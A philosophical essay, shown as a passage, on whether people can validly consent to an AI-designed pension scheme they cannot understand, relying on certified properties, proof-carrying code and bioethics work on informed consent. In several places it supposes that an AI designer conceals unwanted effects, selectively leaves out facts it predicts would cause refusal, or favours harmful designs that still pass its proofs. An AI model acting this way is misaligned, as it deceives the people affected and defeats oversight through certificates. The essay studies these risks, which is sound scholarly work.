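# Consenting to the Verified Properties of an AI-Designed Arrangement Without Understanding Its Design

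## Accepting a guarantee instead of an explanation

Property consent means agreeing to an arrangement because certain facts about it have been certified, without understanding how it works. The term is not established and is used here for convenience. Some computer scientists and political theorists now take seriously the prospect that an AI system far more capable than any person might design an institution, a treaty or an insurance scheme that nobody can understand. The people living under it might then get proofs or audits instead of the reasons they would ordinarily expect.

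An arrangement is a lasting set of rules, institutions or machinery that people live under or take part in, such as a pension fund or a tax code. Its design is its parts, its rules and the way they produce their effects. A property is a true-or-false statement about the arrangement that someone can make without describing the design. For example, a passenger can understand "This lift holds eight people" without having seen the motor. A certificate is evidence offered for a property, such as an auditor's report, a formal proof or the record of a passed test. These certificates differ a good deal in what they establish.

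People have roughly three grounds for accepting something they did not design. They may understand it, trust whoever made it, or check something about it and leave the rest unexamined. Someone joining an ordinary pension fund can read the rules, rely on the actuary's reputation, or look up whether the fund has paid every pension on time for forty years. Most people probably do a little of each.

The long debate in medicine has been over whether patients should trust their physicians or understand their treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, over the 20th century, a doctrine that puts patients in charge of their own care replaced an ethos of trust in the physician's judgement. Checking plays a smaller part in this debate, perhaps because patients can seldom check much about an operation before having it.

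If the designer is an AI of very great ability, understanding is the first basis for consent to fail. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always rested on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all citizens could follow, which rules out reasoning that is opaque to them. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have, and they need only be able to judge its track record. Rost thinks that a large enough gap in ability threatens even this, because people might lose the power to judge the record. A certificate that people can check with simple tools of their own is an attempt to keep some of that power. It would also help people decide whether to join a new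 scheme, which has no record yet.

A certificate still falls well short of an explanation. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate judgement to systems they cannot fully examine. It insists that when the consequences are serious, someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, how it might still fail and whether it answered the question it was asked. A proof that a scheme's charges stay under a limit rules out one way of failing, but it doesn't show what the AI was trying to maximise when it wrote the rules.

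### An invented pension scheme

The following example is invented. An AI designs a pension and insurance scheme for a million people. An ordinary organisation, the operator, would collect members' contributions and make payments as the rules dictate. There are far too many interacting rules for anyone to read, and the AI gives no account of why they work. It certifies five properties instead:

1. No member's monthly payment from the scheme falls below a stated floor.
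2. Contributions never exceed 12% of a member's income.
3. Any member can leave within 60 days with a stated refund.
4. No payment depends on listed personal traits.
5. The scheme stays solvent for 30 years with probability at least 99.9% under a stated economic model.

Testing individual cases could not establish the claims in this list that use "no" or "never". If a payment depended on only a hundred yes-or-no facts about a member, there would be 2^100 possible members, more than 10^30, and testing would cover only the ones tried. A proof can cover them all at once, just as a proof about triangles covers every triangle without measuring any.

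However, the five properties depend on different things. The cap in (2) depends only on the rules, which never set a contribution above 12% of income. Property (5) also depends on a model of the economy. Under that model, the scheme has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of running out of money, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Because an insolvent scheme pays nobody, the floor in (1) should be read to mean only that the rules never set a payment below it. Property (5) covers whether the scheme has the money to pay.

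### Proof-carrying code

Computing has a working precedent for this on a very small scale. An operating system has a core program, the kernel, which controls the machine's memory. Other programs can sometimes run much faster by putting some of their own code inside the kernel, but a mistake or malicious instruction there could corrupt everything. One remedy is to admit only code digitally signed by a trusted author. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula called this remedy weak because it depends on "personal authority," and trusted people make errors and occasionally act maliciously.

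He proposed that the stranger who supplies the code should supply a proof with it. The host, the machine that will run the code, first publishes a safety policy, which states what a visiting program may do and what the host guarantees when it starts one. The supplier then proves that the program follows the policy and attaches the proof. The host checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program from then on without monitoring it.

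*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses a small example to show what the proof establishes. The kernel keeps a table about the users' programs. Each entry has two words of memory, a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's code receives the address *a* of its own entry. It may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never write to the tag or touch another entry. It must also leave certain reserved parts of the processor alone. The sample code adds one to the data word wherever the policy allows that. Necula and Lee deliberately made the code awkward. It fetches the data and adds one before checking the tag, and it finds the tag by adding 8 to *a* and then subtracting 8.

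A mechanical procedure turns this code into a single formula, working backwards from the last instruction. Each read adds the demand that the address be readable, each write adds the demand that it be writable, and each branch splits the demands into cases. In words, the result comes to this:

> For every address *a* and every memory state, if the host's guarantees hold, then *a* + 8 and *a* + 8 − 8 are readable, and *a* + 8 is writable whenever the word at *a* + 8 − 8 is not zero.

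Most of that follows directly from the permissions. The proof also has to show that *a* + 8 − 8 equals *a*. In the processor's 64-bit arithmetic, this holds only if *a* is a valid value to begin with, and the kernel has guaranteed that it is. The kernel works out the formula itself from the code it received, so a proof about some other program will normally not fit. If someone has tampered with the code and the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too. The checker was about five pages long and checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds, and the kernel never had to establish what the code was for.

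Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, short programs that pick out which incoming network messages an application wants to receive. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds for the four filters they tried, the longest of which had 47 instructions. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof and the host only has to check it, which is the division of labour one would want if the supplier were much cleverer than the host. But the policy didn't specify which messages a filter should pick out, so a filter that picked out exactly the wrong ones would still have passed.

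Producing the proofs was the bottleneck. Necula doubted that proving programs safe one by one would scale to realistic sizes, and put more hope in compilers (the tools that translate programs into machine code) that would generate proofs as they translated. AI systems have since changed the outlook. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set-up in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, while a human reviews only the specifications, the exact formal statements that the proofs are about. Conclusions from automated solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, count only if a verified checker accepts a certificate for them. The project certified all 3,726 solver queries in its main evaluation. It also found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could make them report false conclusions as true. A computer's check is therefore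 useful only if one knows which program did the checking and what that program assumes without checking.

Others want to extend the method from programs to conduct. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an AI agent about to book a flight or approve an invoice should attach a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. In *Regulating AGI*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro goes further, proposing to govern very capable systems by "provable contracts". He regards human approval of each decision as too slow and too easy to manipulate, and wants people to set precise rules that machine-checked proofs then enforce. An AI that hands over a pension scheme with five proofs attached goes well beyond these proposals, but in the same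 direction. Gabbay also warns that a certificate shows that a specification holds but cannot by itself show that it was the right specification, a limit that applies to all of these cases.

### From acceptance to permission

The kernel agrees to run the filter on certain terms only in a loose sense. The consent that matters for the pension scheme is what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) calls permissive consent, which releases people from duties. For example, a patient's permission makes a dentist's drilling ordinary treatment rather than assault. Consent is valid when it releases the other party, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. Nobody owes a duty to an operating-system kernel, so when it accepts a filter because a calculation came out right, it releases no one.

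An engineer who runs her own machine and writes its safety policy has in effect agreed to let strangers run programs on it that she will never read, provided the programs follow her rules. Her agreement isn't obviously defective, and it may be the closest existing example of property consent. But she wrote the rules herself and could include whatever she cared about, whereas the members of the pension scheme receive a list that the designer drew up. She also has little at stake outside the rules, because a packet filter that makes bad choices harms the application that supplied it. The members would have to live with any bad choices the pension scheme made within its five guarantees, possibly for decades.

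Nor would flawless proofs make a member's consent valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats consent as valid when the person is capable of deciding, sufficiently informed and acting voluntarily. A member whose employer threatened to dismiss her unless she joined would fail the last condition however good the proofs were. In medicine, the encyclopedia adds, a substantial intervention without such consent is generally impermissible even when it is meant to help the patient. If the same holds for pensions, the operator could wrong a member by deducting 12% of her income under an invalid agreement, although all five properties were true and she ended up richer for it. (Governments do of course collect pension contributions from people who never agreed to them, but they claim a different authority for doing so.)

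If a member is capable and under no pressure, whether her consent is valid depends on whether she is sufficiently informed. There is a respectable case that she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a character in Plato's *Laws* who mocks doctors for lecturing the sick, because the patient "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". Patients today do not learn everything about their treatment either, and nobody thinks they must. A person who wants a secure old age might reasonably prefer five proved sentences to a rulebook that she would sign unread. But people consent to an act under some description of it, and five sentences describe very little of a scheme that will help to decide her income for thirty years, so she may have agreed to the sentences but hardly to the scheme itself.

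Suppose a member understands the five properties, has verified the proofs with a checker she has good reason to rely on, and freely agrees to the scheme. It is hard to argue that such agreement never permits the operator to run the scheme on her, since that would seem to void the agreement of nearly everyone who has ever bought insurance. But it is no easier to argue that her agreement is enough whenever the proofs are sound, because the AI could satisfy all five properties and still have built something she would have refused if she had seen it.

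## Which description of an arrangement consent attaches to

Every act fits many descriptions, so it matters under which description a person consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. He has not consented to being touched for the physician's amusement, even if the hand movements would be identical.

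In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, Onora O'Neill (2001) classifies consent as a propositional attitude, an attitude towards a statement, like belief or hope. Such attitudes are referentially opaque, so a person can hold one towards a statement without holding it towards another statement about the same thing. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. O'Neill argues that consent to a proposal likewise does not extend to its logical implications, effects or finer details. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. She concludes that people consent to rather little, which limits what their consent can justify.

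O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), finds the same thing in a British scandal at Alder Hey Hospital, where doctors had removed organs from children who had died. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had not consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill says that the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are made of tissue.

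In the invented pension scheme, a member who agrees to contributions of at most 12% of her income has, on this view, agreed only to that statement. She has not agreed to pay 12% in the months after her child is born, even if the rules say she must. But reading the rulebook would not help her much. Even if she memorized every rule, she would have consented to the rules as written and still not know most of what they jointly imply. Opacity is a problem for consent to anything complicated, so it gives no special reason to prefer an explanation to a certificate.

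Opacity may also limit permission less tightly than O'Neill supposes. If a woman lends her neighbour her car without considering that it is the oldest in the street, he doesn't wrong her by driving it. Her attitude was opaque, but the permission seems to cover the car however anyone describes it. The Alder Hey parents still have a complaint, but it may rest on what "tissue" would naturally suggest to a grieving parent, and not on a general rule that consent stops short of what it implies. An account of consent has to explain why an unconsidered description matters in the parents' case and not in the car owner's, and philosophers have mostly looked for the explanation in what the person needed to understand.

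### What a person has to understand

Patients regularly fail to grasp basic facts their doctors have just told them. Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), points out that if valid consent requires patients to understand these facts, malpractice is widespread. He distinguishes understanding a rudimentary description of the act, such as "a tube down the throat to collect cells from the stomach", from understanding its context, meaning its purposes, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the alternatives. Nearly everyone in the debate thinks valid consent requires understanding the description, but they disagree about whether it also requires understanding the context.

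In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that valid consent is autonomous authorisation. The patient must authorise the plan herself, not merely go along with it, so she must know what it involves and what her alternatives are. It doesn't matter where she learned this, so a surgeon who needs an operation may already know enough. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Millum and Bromwich read Faden and Beauchamp as requiring her to understand every fact that would change her decision.

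In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) denies that ignorance makes a choice less autonomous. In his example, Seamus, a Scot who knows raccoons only from Disney cartoons, believes they are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. His belief is false because of the size of raccoons, and Taylor argues that facts about raccoons cannot settle whether Seamus is directing himself. But Taylor also holds that consent has stricter requirements than autonomy, and that ignorance can undermine it. A member who knows nothing of a scheme's design could therefore choose it autonomously and still fail to consent to it, so Taylor's claim about autonomy is not enough to support property consent.

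Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, start from communication instead. They see consent as a way to waive particular rights, and they think it requires a successful exchange between the person who asks and the person who answers. Dougherty counts them among those who require the context as well, because they want a meeting of minds over everything the asking party has to disclose. However, Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it ethically better.

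Millum and Bromwich share the interest in communication but require much less. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They interpret the last requirement narrowly. The two parties must share an understanding of what one may now do to the other. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his "yes" permits nothing.

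Their harder case is called Big Needle. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a sample of muscle from Vincent's arm. She asks whether she may insert a needle, and he agrees, imagining the slim hypodermic needle of an ordinary blood test. She is going to use a gun needle, which is so wide that he would have refused had he known. The consent form described it accurately and she had offered to show him the equipment, but he didn't take up the offer. Millum and Bromwich say that the answer depends on what each of them took "needle" to convey in that conversation:

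| What Vincent took her to mean | What the doctor meant | What Vincent has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | The gun needle |
| A hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

Vincent's mental picture doesn't determine what he consented to. If a friend texts a man that she is waiting outside in her car, she has told him where she is, even if he expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. But Vincent hasn't permitted everything the word "needle" could cover. The word can also refer to part of a gramophone, but nobody in a clinic would take the doctor to mean that.

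Millum and Bromwich defend their short list of what a patient must understand with the example of an experimental injection. The injection may carry risks that no scientist has suspected, and a patient who knew of them might well refuse it. If he had to understand every fact that bears on his interests or would change his mind, nobody could consent to an experimental drug. When a doctor hides a risk she knows about, they agree that the patient's consent is invalid, but because she controlled his decision, not because he lacked understanding.

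Dougherty himself holds that a person can consent to an act without believing it will happen, though she must be able to conceive of it. He imagines a patient who is about to have a biopsy but wrongly insists that he is having the same optical examination as last time. The patient tells the nurse that he is happy to consent to either. His consent to the biopsy is valid even though he believes it won't happen.

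Dougherty isn't certain that the person consenting always needs even that much. Suppose a woman agrees when a friend asks to surprise her by doing something to her unannounced. She seems to have consented without knowing what the act will be. One answer is that she has a tacit idea of the things friends do as surprises, so she could reasonably complain that she never agreed to a punch. Now suppose that the friend gently strokes a tendon in her forearm and her fingers curl by themselves, which she had no idea was possible. She may seem to have consented to this too. A defender of the description requirement can reply that nobody can consent to something so new, and that the stroke was permissible because she wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards this reply but calls the debate delicately balanced.

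Dougherty is firmer about context. In one case, a refugee is trapped in a half-destroyed shelter, and a medic who shares no language with her has three options. He could pull her out, with a 50% risk of paralysing her. He could wait for engineers to free her safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills her. Or he could prop up the roof with a beam, which would crush her foot. Using gestures, he conveys only that he could move her, and she gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained as much as he can and she knows what he is offering to do, but Dougherty denies that her consent is valid, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic should therefore do whatever is best for her, as he would if she were unconscious.

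Some philosophers would accept consent from people who know that they understand poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keren and Lev (2022) think that consent remains valid when patients recognise how little they understand and withhold judgement accordingly, and Villiger (2024) thinks that it remains valid when patients recognise this but still prefer the treatment. Taylor reports that Keren and Lev treat false belief, but not ignorance alone, as a threat to autonomy. If they are right, a pension member who says "I have no idea how this works" may be in a better position to consent than one who wrongly assumes, as many probably do, that it works like her father's old pension with some guarantees added.

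### The argument for consenting to properties

These accounts supply most of what a defender of property consent needs. The argument speaks of claims, which are what a person may demand of others, such as that they leave her wages alone. It runs as follows:

1. Valid consent to an act requires a person to grasp it only under the description that fixes which claims she is waiving.
2. Certified properties can supply that description.
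3. The purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives can also be stated as properties.
4. What remains is design.

Therefore, valid consent does not require understanding the design.

Millum and Bromwich accept the first premise, which is close to their own view of what a person must understand. Gopal Sreenivasan roughly accepts it too, partly because independent experts have already reviewed the risks. Faden and Beauchamp reject it because they hold that nobody can autonomously authorise an act without understanding its risks. Dougherty also rejects it, and reads Manson and O'Neill as rejecting it.

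The refugee case seems to support Dougherty's side. She knows exactly which act she is permitting, yet it is hard to believe that her thumbs-up entitles the medic to take an even chance of paralysing her. Millum and Bromwich could reply that her consent is valid and that the medic must refrain for other reasons, such as his duty to look after her. That is consistent, but it means that valid consent gives people rather little protection. The premise is probably too weak as it stands. A defender can give up the word "only", though, because the third premise is meant to supply the context that the refugee lacked.

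Certified properties may not be enough to supply the description, because the five properties of the pension scheme are mostly limits. A patient who is told only that her operation will take under an hour and leave no scar still doesn't know what the surgeon is going to do. A list that describes an act must also state what will be done, for example that the operator will deduct money from your income each month and pay you money after you retire. The operator can add these statements to the list, since they are properties too.

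Big Needle suggests how such a description might still fail. The operator understands the design no better than the members do, so when it offers "a pension scheme with these properties", it can only mean any scheme that has them. If a member understands the offer the same way, then on Millum and Bromwich's account she has permitted the scheme she gets. But she may take it to mean "a pension much like the ones I know, with these properties", just as one version of Vincent thinks of a hypodermic needle when the doctor means medical needles in general. In that case she has permitted a familiar sort of pension, and the AI's scheme may not be one. The operator would have to tell her outright that the scheme might be unlike any she has seen.

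O'Neill might accept the second premise under certain conditions. She warns that a request to evaluate a proposal "whose structure is wholly opaque" may be bogus and legitimize nothing, but she is objecting to requests that have no trustworthy institutions behind them. She doesn't expect such institutions to explain every detail. They must give people accessible reasons to rely on them, propositions they can assess, and simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens. A list of certified properties could meet a good part of these requirements.

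Risks are perhaps the easiest items in the third premise to state as properties. Dougherty observes that someone who cannot understand an operation's side effects may still know that there are some, how likely they are and how bad they are. Property (5) of the pension scheme, which limits the chance of insolvency under an economic model, describes a risk in this way, and a member can weigh it without knowing what chain of events would empty the fund. The floor under monthly payments describes a benefit in the same way. Describing alternatives requires a comparison, such as a proof that under the same model the scheme pays at least as much as an ordinary savings account in 95% of cases. The member would also need to know that she could keep her money and not join any scheme.

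Purposes are harder to verify. "The AI designed this scheme to give its members a steady income" qualifies as a property, but a scheme built for a different purpose could satisfy every proof about contributions and payments. Dougherty suggests that the purposes of a research study could be among the facts that researchers ought to disclose but participants need not understand for their consent to be valid. This may help by reducing what members must understand, but the operator would still need a way to disclose a purpose it cannot verify.

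Faden and Beauchamp, as Millum and Bromwich read them, could accept the third premise for some members and not for others. If a member must understand whatever would tip her decision, then a member who cares how the arrangement works may need to understand some facts about that. Such facts can often go on the list. Suppose the scheme pays long-lived members partly out of what others forfeit by dying early. She can learn this from one sentence, without needing to know how the rules calculate the forfeits, and refuse if she finds it ghoulish.

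The same is true of the fact that nobody understands the design. A person may reasonably dislike living under rules that no human being can follow, however they affect her income. Proving more properties doesn't remove this objection. But the operator can state openly that the design is opaque, so that she can refuse for that reason and those who join do so in the acknowledged ignorance that Keren and Lev have in mind.

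The fourth premise is false if it means that everything left off the list is machinery. For instance, the scheme might strain marriages in which only one partner is a member, which would be an unlisted effect and not part of the design. But the defender's conclusion doesn't depend on this premise. If the description and the context can both be given as properties, members don't need to understand the design. The defender would need the fourth premise only to show that a particular list was complete. Even if the argument against requiring people to understand the design is sound, it doesn't settle how much of the scheme's conduct their agreement permits.

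### How much the "yes" permits

Suppose a member who earns 3,000 a month has contributed 5% of her pay for eight years. In the ninth year the rules raise her contribution to 12% for seven months and then lower it to 5% again. She pays 1,470 more than she would have at 5%, and nobody can tell her why. All five properties still hold. Did she permit the operator to take the extra money?

If her agreement covers only what the properties describe, perhaps she did not agree to the increase. She agreed to a scheme in which contributions never exceed 12%, and on O'Neill's strict view that isn't agreement to this increase, for this long, in this year. The operator would then be taking money without permission from her and, all the time, from other members. But if her agreement covers whatever the rules require within the five limits, her consent is very general, and bioethicists have long distrusted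 such consent.

O'Neill describes a similar dilemma in medicine. Nobody can reasonably ask patients to consent to every detail of a treatment, or donors to every detail of how researchers will use their tissue. But she thinks that, given the logic of consent, we also can't assume that agreement to one statement extends to others. After the scandals at Alder Hey and the Bristol Royal Infirmary, people drafting British guidelines disagreed about whether to ask for specific consent, given separately to each proposal, or generic consent, given to a range of proposals with a single signature. Researchers who collect tissue can seldom say how they will want to use it later, and by then the donor may be dead.

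#### If it covers only the stated properties

The best answer to the narrow reading is that people can consent to a range of outcomes. Dougherty's patient agreed to either of two procedures, so he permitted the biopsy even though he expected the other one. A borrower with a variable-rate mortgage permits the bank to charge whatever rate the contract produces, and she cannot object to 5.2% on the ground that she never considered that rate. Similarly, the pension member can agree that the operator may deduct whatever the rules set, up to 12% of her income. She has then expressly permitted each deduction within that limit. O'Neill denies that consent extends to the more specific aspects of a proposal, but if that denial applied here, it would also mean that the borrower had not consented to the 5.2% rate.

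This answer works only if the operator asks members for permission to deduct any amount up to 12%, for reasons that nobody will be able to give them. A member who agrees to that has little ground to complain about the seven months. The statement "Contributions never exceed 12%" is a promise about the scheme and doesn't ask for that permission.

The answer becomes weaker as the scheme's conduct becomes less familiar. Suppose the AI finds that old people cost the scheme less when they live near others who can look in on them. It writes rules that pay small bonuses in certain districts, and home address isn't among the traits that property (4) lists. Over twenty years, a third of the members move house. Each bonus is an ordinary payment, and members expressly agreed to payments, but none of them had imagined a pension scheme that would resettle them. People have no general right not to be offered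 money, so it is debatable whether the bonuses wrong anyone. If they do, consent to "payments" seems a poor excuse. The case is like that of the friend's curling fingers, except that it affects twenty years of people's lives. An AI much more inventive than any human designer would presumably produce more such cases.

#### If it covers everything within the limits

On the broader reading, we need not ask whether each deduction had its own permission, but the member's agreement then looks like the generic consent of a tissue donor. O'Neill allows that consent can be too vague and general to legitimate anything, but she also thinks that trying to make consent ever more specific is bound to fail, because there is always another detail to add and the details eventually overwhelm people. In the discussion after her 2003 paper, she accepted generic consent, with proper safeguards, for later studies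 that use anonymised data. The questioner had suggested that such studies could not harm the people concerned, whereas a pension arrangement can harm its members.

A defender of property consent can answer that the agreement is general only within firm limits. A donor who signs for "any future research" may have no idea how far the research could go, but the pension member knows the largest share of her income that the operator can take, even in circumstances that nobody has imagined. Dougherty argues, in his principle of assumed risk, that a person who has tried and failed to understand some of what the other party told her can sometimes take on the risks of not understanding it, if she knows roughly how large they are. He excludes the central facts that the refugee lacked, such as the existence and size of the major risks. So the member could take responsibility for not knowing why her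 contribution rose, if she knew how far it could rise.

This is a good answer where the limits apply. The 12% cap limits what she pays, but none of the five properties limits how far the scheme may reshape where she lives, so the defender has to appeal to unwritten limits. That is not strange, since the friend who agreed to a surprise had not agreed to a punch, and Vincent had not agreed to a gramophone needle. A pension scheme presumably has tacit limits too, and one might be that it will not move its members around the country.

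Because of the tacit limits, the member hasn't agreed to everything the scheme might do. But the AI proved only that the scheme respects the five listed limits, and nobody has proved that it respects the tacit ones. If it crosses one, the operator cannot rely on her consent, however good the proofs were. Her agreement might therefore permit almost everything the operator does but not the resettlement bonuses, and neither of them would necessarily know this when she signed.

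O'Neill's answer to the dilemma is to let people decide how much they learn. A patient gets a short, accurate account with more detailed layers behind it, and can withdraw her consent where that is possible. If she stops at the first layer, she has judged it sufficient and nobody has deceived her. For the pension scheme, the deeper layers could be further properties rather than the rules themselves, which would not be useful to members. A member might ask whether any payment depends on where she lives, and the AI might prove that none does or show her a case in which one does. That would have revealed the bonuses before she joined, but few people would think to ask whether a pension scheme would lead them to move house.

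## What a list of certified properties leaves out

Suppose a member of the pension scheme learns in her twelfth year of membership that the scheme has been paying people to move house, and says she would never have joined if she had known. All five certified properties are still true, and nobody lied to her. Philosophers call a fact a deal-breaker if knowing it would have led the person to refuse. Any list short enough to read will leave out many facts, and some of them will be deal-breakers for somebody.

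Philosophers have argued about deal-breakers mostly in connection with sex. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), considers someone who lies about his profession to a partner who would have refused him had she known the truth. He argues that the lie invalidates her consent, and that sleeping with her is therefore seriously wrong. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), say the opposite view is widely held, that lying to a partner about one's hair colour, job or romantic intentions is only a minor wrong. Tilton and Ichikawa observe in *Not What I Agreed To* that many people also think some lies matter far more than others. Ordinary opinion may be more lenient still. In experiments that Sommers reports in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), lay people tended to count an agreement as consent even when it was obtained by deception, in surgery, research and contracts as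 well as in sex.

The pension case is milder than any of these, because it involves no lie. People often take jobs and buy houses without knowing something that would have stopped them, and usually they can complain only of bad luck. The member has a complaint about her consent only if somebody had a duty to tell her about the bonuses.

### Who owed her the fact

In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) compare two researchers who are testing a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. The first researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be risks nobody has found yet, and he agrees to take the drug. The second researcher also knows about C, but she tells her volunteer the same things. Only the first volunteer's consent seems valid, although both men understood the same facts. Bromwich and Millum conclude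 that the difference lies in what the researchers did. By withholding C, the second researcher decided what her volunteer could consider, and so took control of a choice that belonged to him.

Bromwich and Millum call this fraudulent disclosure, though it requires no bad intention. In 1963, three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test that would raise a lump for a few weeks. The researchers thought it made no difference that the cells were cancerous, and that the word "cancer" would only frighten people. But if they expected the word to frighten people, they had reason to think it would affect the patients' decisions, which is why Bromwich and Millum say they should have used it.

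Millum and Bromwich later turned the idea into a test. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), they say that a person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it bears on the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. They point out that a list can mislead by omission. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it. If a doctor listed the risks without mentioning the headache, most patients would infer that there was no such risk, because they expect a clinician to mention any common, non-trivial risk.

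A member would probably read the five certified properties in the same way. They concern payments, contributions, leaving, discrimination and solvency, which seem to cover everything that could go wrong with a pension. If the AI knew that the bonuses would lead a third of the members to move, and had reason to think that some would refuse for that reason, its list misled them even though every sentence in it was true. Giving them the full rulebook would hardly have helped. Bromwich and Millum also count it as fraudulent disclosure when a researcher explains a study in jargon he has good reason to believe the volunteer cannot follow.

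But the operator asks for the member's consent, and the operator may have known nothing about the resettlement. On Bromwich and Millum's account, an ignorant researcher has not taken control of anyone's decision, even if her ignorance is negligent and all her colleagues know about the risk. She has wronged the volunteer in a different way, and his consent may still be valid. They make an exception for a researcher who chooses not to learn something she has reason to believe would matter to him. An operator that avoided asking the AI what else the scheme would do, for fear of the answer, would fall under that exception. If the operator asked and the AI concealed the effect, the AI would be the one controlling the member's decision. Dougherty notes that a gunman's threat can invalidate a patient's consent even when the doctor cannot prevent the threat. The AI's concealment might likewise invalidate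 the member's consent to the operator.

Dougherty bases disclosure on a duty to help the other person choose. In Hazardous Waste, an example he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, officials dig up dangerous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. Who is responsible depends not only on what the pedestrian believed and wanted, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable care and publicised the danger. Dougherty says they had a "facilitative duty" to put the pedestrian in a good enough position to decide whether to enter. If he went in because they failed in this duty, they cannot use his choice to justify their part in his injury.

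He applies the same principle to consent in a case called Uninformed. A physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. He signed only because the physician failed to tell him, so the physician cannot appeal to the signature. If the patient would have signed anyway, the physician has been negligent, but the consent is still valid. So if two members of the pension scheme never hear about the bonuses, and only one of them would have refused to join had she known, only she can complain that her consent was invalid.

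For Dougherty, the duty extends to what the person asking for consent can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn him of dangers that nobody had discovered, but a researcher who did so in 2000 would have had one. This makes Dougherty stricter about careless ignorance than Bromwich and Millum. If an operator never thinks to ask the AI about side effects, it may still have its members' consent on Bromwich and Millum's account, but probably not on Dougherty's. His view seems to suit the pension scheme better, since the operator can ask the AI with almost no effort.

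Dougherty allows people to take responsibility for not knowing facts they were offered and chose not to read, so a member who ignores the list can't complain about what was on it. But even the most careful reader of the five properties would not have learned about the bonuses.

The operator could announce from the start that the scheme has effects it cannot list, but this may help less than expected. Bromwich and Millum imagine a researcher who signs a lucrative contract not to reveal a drug's risks and then tells volunteers that she won't reveal them. They think she had no right to sign the contract, because she already had a duty to disclose. An operator that buys an inexplicable design because it is profitable is in a somewhat similar position, although she withholds facts she has, whereas the operator doesn't have them. Lacking the facts is a good defence if nobody could have obtained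 them, but a poor one if the AI would have supplied them on request.

### How much the designer should tell

A designer that can foresee thousands of effects has to choose which ones to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors should disclose.

The professional standard requires disclosing whatever professionals in the field conventionally mention. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it, partly because they think patients should decide what is relevant. It also gives an AI designer hardly any guidance, because designing institutions that nobody can understand is not an established profession. If we borrowed the conventions of actuaries, we would probably get something like the five properties.

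Under the reasonable-person standard, the designer must disclose whatever a reasonable person would find pertinent. The resettlement plainly qualifies. But if 3,000 of the scheme's effects qualify and each takes a minute to read about, a member would need 50 hours to read about them all. According to the encyclopedia, medical forms that include every very serious risk can already be so long that people understand them less well. The AI would have to group the effects or leave some out, and each time it would regain some of the control that Bromwich and Millum want to deny it.

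The individual standard requires disclosing the facts that this particular person would find pertinent given her own values, even if those values are unreasonable. Doctors can seldom know which facts these are, so Millum and Bromwich advise researchers to begin with what people can be expected to find relevant and then ask whether the volunteer wants to know more. An AI that knew each member well could give each of them a short list of what she in particular would mind. The hardest standard for a doctor to meet might therefore be the easiest for an AI. However, an AI that can predict what would make a member refuse can also leave out exactly those facts. On Millum and Bromwich's test, the AI has to disclose more because it can make these predictions, but none of the five proofs would reveal whether it had done so.

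### A million designs with the same certificate

The chance that a certified design has an effect the members would refuse to accept depends on how the AI chose it. Suppose a million designs satisfy all five properties, and 10,000 of them (1%) have such an effect. The AI picks one and correctly proves that it satisfies all five properties.

If the choice has nothing to do with the effect, as in a fair lottery among the million, the chance of getting a design with the effect is 1%. Now suppose the AI favours the effect, so that each design that has it is *w* times as likely to be chosen as each design that lacks it. The chance is then

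10,000*w* / (10,000*w* + 990,000) = *w* / (*w* + 99).

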